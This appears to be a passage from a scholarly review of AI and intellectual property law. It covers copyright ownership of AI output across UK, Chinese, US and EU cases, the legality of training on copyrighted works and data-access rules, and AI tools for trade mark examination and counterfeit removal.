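China has no equivalent of section 9(3), so its courts have had to apply the ordinary test of originality. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen heard a claim by the technology company Tencent over a stock-market report that its program Dreamwriter had written in two minutes. A competitor had republished the report and argued that it had no copyright because no human had created it. The court disagreed and found human originality in the developers' earlier work, which included choosing the types of data, the conditions that would trigger an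 article, the templates and the training of the fact-checking model. It awarded Tencent 1,500 yuan, or about $216.

Guadamuz, relying on a press report, took the decision as proof that a court can bypass human authorship. Matulionyte and Lee's fuller account suggests the opposite, since the court looked for human choices and found them. They also doubt that the reasoning applies to models whose developers cannot foresee the output. Because Tencent both built and used Dreamwriter, the court did not have to choose between a developer and a user.

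*Feilin v Baidu*, which the Beijing Internet Court had decided that April, does separate the two. Feilin, a law firm, had published an article about litigation in the film industry. The article drew on a report with charts that a legal database had produced from a keyword search. Feilin won because it had added original content. The court held that neither the programmer nor the user was an author of the automatic report, because the programmer had not run the search and typing a keyword is not original expression.

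The court went beyond the law and suggested that the user should have some rights in such a report anyway. It reasoned that the programmer already earns money from licences, while the user has a reason to publish the result. Matulionyte and Lee treat this as at most the judge's personal view of good policy. They also object that Feilin had typed only the word "film", so neither its contribution nor its investment justified an exclusive right.

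Later Chinese rulings have been more favourable to users. In *Li v Liu* (2023), the same Beijing court held that a man who had generated an image owned copyright in it because his prompts had determined certain details. In another case that the UK Government describes, a plaintiff who had generated an image and then edited it with other software won compensation from two businesses that had used it. Both decisions rest on what the user contributed, so they do not help someone who enters a single keyword and accepts the output unchanged.

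### Should the AI's owner own the output?

Matulionyte and Lee assume in their article that AI output should have copyright, and argue that it should belong to whoever owns the AI. They take the idea from the first English judgment on Thaler's DABUS applications. Mr Justice Smith refused the patents in 2020 but observed that the owner of a fruit tree generally owns the fruit.

Their best argument is that the rule would make ownership certain. Nobody would have to work out whether the developer, the trainer or the user contributed most, and a work would still have an owner even if each of them contributed little. Co-ownership would also be rarer. If a musician makes a song with Google's Magenta software, and the musician and Google both count as owners, each may need the other's permission to license it. Where the rule gives the wrong result, the parties can change it by contract.

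They also argue that owners would be more willing to give others access to their AI. They think IBM, for example, would not have opened Watson, its question-answering system, to outside firms if those firms had owned everything Watson produced. The behaviour of AI companies since then counts against this. OpenAI told the UK Government that it does not claim copyright in generated outputs, yet it still sells access, apparently because subscription fees are enough of an incentive.

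The rule works worst for users, who are the people most likely to care about the output. Matulionyte and Lee give the example of a media company that licenses a system to write articles, which then belong to someone else. They considered requiring the owner to control the AI as well, as Thaler did, but rejected this because neither the owner nor the licensee would then qualify. They rely instead on competition, since users can leave a supplier whose terms are too harsh. That may protect a media company, but they concede that ordinary users have no power to negotiate.

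There is also a tension in how they treat contribution. They object that the user in *Feilin* did so little, but their own rule lets a company that buys an AI own the AI's output without contributing anything. They answer that ownership should follow investment, but a business that pays for a licence and for staff to run the system has invested too. Even the fruit-tree analogy supports the licensee, because someone who rents an orchard normally keeps the apples.

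The analogy was always weak authority. Matulionyte and Lee quote a footnote in which Smith says that it would be "contrary to my conclusion" if ownership were enough to transfer the right to a patent. The UK Supreme Court then rejected the argument in December 2023, in the judgment that ended Thaler's British case. Lord Kitchin, who had also decided *Nova*, held that the principle concerns physical things produced by other physical things and does not extend to inventions. Copyright already follows a different principle, since someone who lends a camera does not own the photographs the borrower takes. Parliament could still adopt an AI-owner rule, but it would have to do so on policy grounds alone.

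### Who owns one picture?

Suppose an advertising agency licenses an image model from the developer that built and owns it. An employee asks the model for a watercolour of a red bicycle outside a bakery and uses the first result, unchanged, in an advertisement.

| Approach | Probable owner of the picture |
|---|---|
| Section 9(3), as the UK Government reads it | The agency: the employee is the deemed author, and employers own what staff make at work |
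| Section 9(3), following *Nova* | The developer, if building the model counts as making the arrangements |
| Guadamuz | The agency, as the user, but only if the picture is original |
| *Tencent* | Nobody, unless the developer's choices shaped this picture |
| *Feilin* | Nobody has copyright, but the agency might have some lesser right |
| *Li v Liu* | Probably nobody, because one short prompt settles few details |
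| The AI-owner rule | The developer, unless the licence says otherwise |
| US and EU law | Nobody |

The differences matter less than they seem between the agency and the developer, because the licence can transfer any copyright from one to the other, but they matter a great deal if a rival agency copies the picture. A contract binds only its parties, so if nobody owns copyright in the picture, no licence can help the agency stop the rival. Assuming a court would apply it, section 9(3) makes a practical difference here because it allows someone to own that copyright.

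The employee could also improve the agency's position by contributing more to the work. The US Copyright Office accepts works in which a person has arranged or modified AI-generated material creatively enough, and it has registered hundreds of works containing such material. UK law also protects these AI-assisted works, without relying on section 9(3).

### Will the rule survive?

In March 2026 the UK Government proposed to remove the protection. It had asked for evidence that the rule is beneficial and received very little. Of those who answered the relevant questions in its online survey, 78% did not want to keep the rule. Many of them were writers, artists and others in the creative industries who compete with AI output, so the percentage is a poor guide to wider opinion. The fact that few AI companies defended the rule is more informative.

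The government also argues that the original reasons for the rule no longer apply. Generating a picture now costs almost nothing, and the database right probably covers compilations such as weather data. The US and China have no such rule, yet both attract more AI investment than the UK. These arguments match the case against new rights that Hilty, Hoffmann and Scheuerer make earlier in the book, and they weaken the assumption behind Matulionyte and Lee's article.

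Removal would affect media unevenly, because AI-generated music and video would still be protected as sound recordings and films, which need no human creativity, while purely AI-generated text and pictures would lose their protection. Some respondents proposed a short entrepreneurial right instead, most suggesting two to ten years. That would treat media more alike, but justifying it would still require evidence that someone would produce less without it.

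The rule remains law for now. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) says removal is likely but deferred while the government monitors how people use the protection, and Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) still treats the definition in section 178 as current. Academic opinion is divided. *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025) argues for repeal based on the lobbying and drafting behind the rule. *Submission* (2025), a response to the UK consultation, asks Parliament to extend the rule expressly to generative AI, arguing that such systems are more than tools but not fully creative.

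By contrast, the government of Hong Kong, where Lee teaches, concluded in a July 2024 consultation paper that the existing provisions on computer-generated works already protect AI output and give enough incentive to invest. *Reviving 'computer-generated works'* challenges that position. Hong Kong's provisions are also uncertain, as the UK's are, because Hong Kong courts have hardly tested them. By 2023 Lee had moved on to other subjects, and his CV lists work that year on fashion, the metaverse and digital tokens but nothing further on authorless works.

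## Who should control data for AI, and how well can AI enforce rights?

Developers copy other people's works to train AI models, so copyright matters before a model produces any output. Five of the book's chapters are about who may use those works and other data, and two are about using AI to enforce rights.

### Why training involves copying

Benjamin Sobel, who wrote the chapter on training data, described the copying in a 2017 article. He attached the article to his 2019 comments to the US Patent and Trademark Office, *Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation*.

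The clearest copying happens when a developer downloads or scans works into a dataset. The training program then duplicates the data many times. Sobel thinks these temporary copies matter little, partly because American courts set statutory damages per work, not per copy.

The finished model may also be a copy. Sobel gives the example of a program that a master's student trained on every frame of *Blade Runner* to redraw them. The result looked like a rough bootleg, and Sobel finds it plausible to treat such a model as a derivative work. Most models do not reproduce their training data so closely, but one that has learned the quirks of particular songs may produce something very similar to them.

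Courts have since disagreed about whether a model contains copies. In November 2025 the High Court in London held, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of memorised song lyrics. Simple prompts had made those models reproduce the lyrics almost word for word, which makes the two rulings easier to reconcile.

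### Sobel's four kinds of training data

In the book, Sobel sorts uses of machine learning by the data they need. The abstract posted on infojustice lists four categories, and his earlier writing gives examples.

Public-domain data has no copyright protection, usually because the copyright has expired. The Next Rembrandt, a project that generated a new portrait in the painter's style, used such data.

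Large internet platforms have a great deal of licensed data, because people who upload photographs or posts usually accept terms that let the platform reuse them. Reusing this data is lawful, but it favours companies that already have many users.

A "market-encroaching" use takes copyrighted works without permission, for a purpose that threatens the market for their expression. An example is training a program on songs to write background music, since a film-maker may license the cheaper AI music instead of paying a composer.

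"Non-market-encroaching" uses also copy copyrighted works without permission, but they draw only on elements that copyright does not protect. For example, facial recognition software trained on photographs learns the geometry of faces, which the photographers did not create.

Sobel argues that copyright can regulate only the market-encroaching uses, which are a small part of AI. He adds that the usual copyright remedies suit these uses badly. A court order to stop using the songs would end the music program without paying any composer. Such an order might be what people want against facial recognition, but copyright isn't meant to protect their faces, and the person in a photograph seldom owns the copyright.

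American law deals with unauthorised copying mainly through fair use, under which a judge weighs four factors. The most important are the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the work. Google scanned over 20 million books for a search engine, and an appeal court allowed this in 2015 because the search engine gave people information about the books, not a substitute for them. Sobel thinks this reasoning does not help a music generator, whose value comes from the expression in the songs. He also warns that if courts reject fair use, AI development may stop or move abroad, but if they accept it, companies may take the earnings of the authors whose work they used.

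In June 2025 two federal judges in California disagreed about this argument. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He rejected the complaint that the model would produce competing books. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. In *Kadrey v Meta*, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had produced too little evidence of harm. But he thought training without permission would often be unlawful because a model can flood the market with competing works, which is essentially Sobel's point about market encroachment. Sobel's expectation that such uses would be a narrow group has held up less well, because chatbots and image generators are now among the main uses of AI.

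### Is the real problem a missing exception?

Many scholars and lawmakers think the law needs a new exception for AI training. Sobel traces the problem to two older features of copyright. First, the threshold of originality is low. An American court once remarked that a copyist whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could claim copyright in the resulting variation. Second, copyright requires no formalities such as registering or marking a work. As a result, almost every snapshot and forum post has an owner. Most of these owners never asked for the right and are hard to find.

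This diagnosis is convincing for snapshots and forum posts but less so for the works that owners sue over, such as novels, songs and newspaper articles. These would pass a much stricter test of originality, and their publishers would register them. Registration would help developers find the owners, but it would not settle whether developers have to pay them.

Sobel's preferred model is the text and data mining exception in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Article 3 lets research and cultural heritage organisations copy works for computer analysis. Article 4 extends this to everyone else, including companies, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. Sobel regards this opt-out as a disguised formality, because owners must act to keep their works out of training. It helps that the formality is disguised, because the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, bars countries from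 making foreign authors' rights depend on formalities.

He had been less favourable to the opt-out in his 2019 comments. He wrote that it was too broad, because owners could block even uses that take none of their expression, and too narrow, because owners could only withhold their works or give them away. The second criticism seems overstated, as an owner who opts out can then sell a licence. But individual licences for millions of works are very expensive to negotiate, so the chapter calls for rules that make paid use easier. Rosati (2025), in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*, calls licensing "inescapable", though the record industry's trade body commissioned that work.

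The EU's AI Act has since required developers of general-purpose models to respect these opt-outs and publish a summary of their training content. Buick (2025) argues in *Copyright and AI training data* that transparency alone is not enough. A novelist may learn from a summary that a developer used a certain collection of books, but still needs a legal right that the developer has infringed.

### He's semi-open exception for China

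Tianxiang He does look for the answer in exceptions, because Chinese judges have little power to create their own. Chinese copyright law has a closed list of uses that need no permission. The list includes private study and making a few copies for teaching or scientific research, neither of which fits a company that copies millions of works.

The revision that took effect in June 2021 added a thirteenth item, for "other circumstances prescribed by laws and administrative regulations". *The Copyright Limitations of the 2020 Copyright Law of China* (2024) explains that this lets legislators add exceptions but gives courts no new freedom. A 2014 draft would have let judges recognise uses outside the list. Under the final text, a use must be on the list, must not affect the normal use of the work, and must not unreasonably damage the owner's interests.

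Some Chinese courts had gone beyond the list anyway, including in a case over Google's book scanning. The Supreme People's Court encouraged them in 2011 with an opinion that borrowed the four American fair use factors. He thinks this helped in difficult cases but was unconstitutional, so he wants the legislature to act.

In the book, he proposes a semi-open exception for AI data analysis. The law would keep its list of exceptions but word the item on data analysis loosely enough for judges to apply it to new technology. The proposal is modelled on Japan's law, which since 2018 has allowed the use of works for purposes other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings expressed in them. He praises Japan in his later project report, *The Challenge of Artificial Intelligence to The Copyright Law*, for working from its own legal tradition rather than just following the American model. China could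 adopt something similar by regulation, using the thirteenth item on its list, without revising the statute again.

The plan is practical, but it may not cover the most disputed uses. Sobel reads the Japanese wording as protecting only non-expressive uses, so a program that learns from songs to write songs might fall outside it. A Chinese exception with the same wording would help makers of facial recognition more than makers of music generators.

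China does not appear to have filled the gap. MLex reports that Guan Yuying of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told a forum that the law has no fair use exception for training large models on copyrighted works. Another leading scholar argues that most AI training in China fails the legal standard for fair use, according to MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate*. In a case about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, courts in Hangzhou held an AI platform liable for its part in its users' infringing images, which is a separate issue from training a general model. Lou (2025), in *Develop-Fair Use for Artificial Intelligence*, compares that case with *Bartz* and *Kadrey* and wants judges to treat fair use for AI as a flexible balancing tool instead of a fixed category. He's objection to the 2011 opinion would also apply to Lou's proposal, unless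 the legislature first gave judges that power.

### Access to data and the database right

Kung-Chung Liu and Shufeng Zheng look at data more generally, including data that firms generate specifically for AI. They conclude that access to data matters more to the AI industry than protection, which fits the book's earlier argument that AI tools need few new exclusive rights. They favour a fair dealing clause to allow this access. Fair dealing is the British and Commonwealth counterpart to fair use, but courts traditionally consider whether a use was fair only if the statute names its purpose, such as research or criticism.

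A fair dealing clause that named data analysis would be more predictable than American fair use and more adaptable than a detailed exception. But it would excuse copying only by people who already have access to the data. If a hospital group or a search engine keeps its records on its own servers, a fair dealing defence doesn't give a rival access to them.

Matthias Leistner's *Protection of and Access to Data under European Law* deals with that problem in EU law. It discusses how to keep the infrastructure for exchanging data open and fit new access rights together with existing IP. Copyright protects a database only if its selection or arrangement is original, and it does not extend to the contents. The sui generis database right is a bigger obstacle to access because it does cover the contents. If a law entitled an independent garage to a car's repair data, the manufacturer might reply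 that the data is part of its protected database, so lawmakers need to say which right prevails.

Leistner identifies three groups of rules that could open up data:

- minimum rights for the lawful users of connected devices, such as cars and farm machines
- rights of access for competitors and other businesses
- the exclusion of public bodies' databases from the database right, so that anyone can use them

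He also criticises the database right itself and proposes reforms to it, according to Kozlova's review, *Intellectual property law*.

Much of this has since become law. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, entitles users of connected products to the data the products generate and lets them pass it to another company. It also stops manufacturers from using the database right to block this. A European Parliament (2022) study of the draft included sections on excluding machine-generated data from that right and on the need for further reform.

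The courts had also narrowed the right. Derclaye finds that it did not bring the benefits its makers intended, and that the EU Court of Justice significantly changed its scope in June 2021, in *CV-Online Latvia v Melons*. The court required the owner to show a risk to its investment, so copying a substantial part of a database is no longer enough by itself to infringe the right. *A vanishing right* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2022) goes further and questions whether what remains is worth the legal uncertainty, since no official evaluation has found a positive economic effect.

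Abolishing the database right would not make all data available, because a company can also keep its data secret. Leistner and Antoine (2023) discuss how both trade secrets and the database right can conflict with access to data. Solow-Niederman (2026) describes how a leading AI developer can treat data as public enough to scrape but private enough to keep secret once it is in a training set. If both arguments succeed, the developer can take data from others without sharing any.

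### A job for competition authorities?

Anselm Kamperman Sanders thinks competition authorities should lead oversight of access to the data needed to develop AI. He builds on the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI and on the growth of connected devices, which constantly send data to platform operators. Kasznar Fekete, in The Trademark Reporter, quotes his view that the authorities "will have to provide the necessary regulatory oversight" of platforms' training datasets.

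This addresses the weakness in Liu and Zheng's proposal, because a competition authority can order a company to share its data. But ordinary competition law is slow. An authority usually has to define a market, prove that the company dominates it and show abuse, by which time a rival may have given up. It also works badly where several large companies hold similar data and none is dominant. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 avoids some of these problems by imposing duties in advance on the largest platforms, including a duty on search engines to share certain search data with rivals on fair terms. The Act supports Kamperman Sanders's aim, though it relies more on regulation than on traditional competition law.

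Too much access can also do harm. A firm that must hand over an expensive dataset may not build the next one, and medical or location data can reveal much about individuals. An authority would therefore have to decide what price the rival pays and what data the holder may leave out.

### The Asian and European answers compared

Sag's *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training* compares countries by whether they allow commercial use, require developers to have lawful access and let owners opt out. These criteria show the main difference between Asian and European law.

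| Place | Commercial training | Owner's opt-out | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Allowed | None in the statute | Purpose must not be enjoyment of the work; no unreasonable harm to owners |
| Singapore | Allowed | None, even by contract | Lawful access |
| EU | Allowed | Yes, except against research and heritage organisations | Lawful access |
| Hong Kong (proposed) | Allowed | Yes | Lawful access; no exception where a licensing scheme exists |
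| China | No specific exception | Not applicable | The closed list and two further tests |

Japan and Singapore put developers first. Both let AI companies use works without paying, in the hope of attracting investment, according to CEPA's *AI Boom or Copyright Doom*. Singapore's 2021 copyright exception covers any freely available work, and websites cannot override it in their terms of use, as Asia IP's *Computational data analysis exception in Singapore's Copyright Act 2021* explains. The exception is already under discussion again in the Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception* (2026).

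EU law lets copyright owners refuse commercial data mining of their works, so they can charge for permission. This helps large publishers most, because they can reserve their rights properly and afford to negotiate. An illustrator whose pictures circulate on other people's websites may find it hard to attach a reservation to every copy.

Hong Kong shows that the difference is not simply regional. Its government's 2024 proposal mixes the EU, Japanese and Singaporean approaches, according to Clifford Chance's *Hong Kong government proposes to introduce copyright exception* (2024). The Standard's *AI exceptions set for copyright laws* reports that most respondents other than copyright owners supported it. If owners can opt out and any licensing scheme displaces the exception, the result will be closer to the EU's approach than to Japan's.

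Leistner and Kamperman Sanders want to make copying lawful and also make companies share data, while He mainly wants to make copying lawful. An AI industry needs both lawful copying and shared data. Singapore's copyright exception lets a start-up copy the open web freely but gives it no right to a rival's private data. A start-up in the EU can receive data from a customer's machines but has to check millions of web pages for opt-outs. None of the exceptions in the table makes the developer pay, so Sobel's wish for a system of paid use remains largely unmet.

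### What trade mark software could do

Anke Moerland and Conrado Freitas examined how far AI can assess trade marks, the signs customers use to identify who made a product. They looked at tools used by the EU's trade mark office, WIPO and Australia's IP office, among others, and compared what the tools did with what the law requires an examiner to decide.

| Task | Finding, about 2020 |
|---|---|
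| Searching for earlier registered marks | Tools could do it |
| Recognising and comparing images | Tools could do it |
| Sorting goods and services into classes | Tools could do it |
| Finding earlier rights that nobody registered | A limit of the tools |
| Judging whether a sign merely describes the product or offends morality | Needed a human examiner |
| Deciding whether customers would confuse two marks | Needed a human examiner |

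Judging whether a trademark would confuse customers takes more than comparing images. Suppose a company applies to register a drawing of a crown for shoes, and another firm already owns a different crown for handbags. Software can rank the two drawings as similar, but the examiner has to decide whether an ordinary customer would think the products came from the same business. That also depends on how closely related shoes and handbags are and how distinctive crowns are in fashion. The word CROWN may also conflict with the drawing, although the two look nothing alike.

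Some of these limits came from the software of the time. A current model can recognise that a drawing of a crown and the word CROWN have the same meaning, so conceptual comparison is now possible. But better software cannot find an unregistered mark that appears in no database, and a judgement about customers needs evidence about the market. Offices have begun to offer AI advice as well as search. Australia's TM Checker, for example, warns small businesses of likely problems before they apply, but it does not decide whether to register the mark.

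### Detecting and removing counterfeits

Daniel Seng's chapter is about online marketplaces, which have so many listings that automation is hard to avoid. Detection software searches the listings for suspicious names, pictures and prices, then records and reports what it finds. An automated takedown system can then remove a listing without human review. Seng accepts that trade mark owners need such systems, but according to The Trademark Reporter, he finds that they make errors, are inconsistent and lack transparency.

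Even a small error rate matters at this scale. Suppose a marketplace has a million listings, of which 10,000 are counterfeit, and its software correctly classifies 99% of each kind. It catches 9,900 counterfeits but also flags 9,900 genuine listings, so half of the listings it flags are genuine. A seller who does not know why a listing was removed cannot easily contest the removal. The software must also distinguish infringement from lawful uses of a brand name, such as the sale of a second-hand watch or a compatible printer cartridge.

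Seng proposes that reform concentrate on the indirect liability of intermediaries, meaning a platform's responsibility for infringements by its sellers, and that some kind of insurance scheme be set up. Insurance could make sense because no system will catch every counterfeit, and a pool of premiums could compensate brand owners without making the platform liable for each one it misses. A platform with a poor record might also pay higher premiums. But the scheme would need to cover sellers who lose business through wrongful removals, because if only brand owners can claim, a platform saves money by removing anything doubtful.

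The EU has since addressed the opacity of removals more directly than platforms' liability for listings. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, platforms must give sellers reasons for a removal and tell them if software made the decision, and they cannot let software alone decide complaints. Marketplaces must also collect traders' contact details. The act keeps the older rule that a platform is not liable for illegal listings it does not know about, provided it acts quickly once it does. Platforms therefore still have a reason to remove a listing first and hear the seller afterwards.
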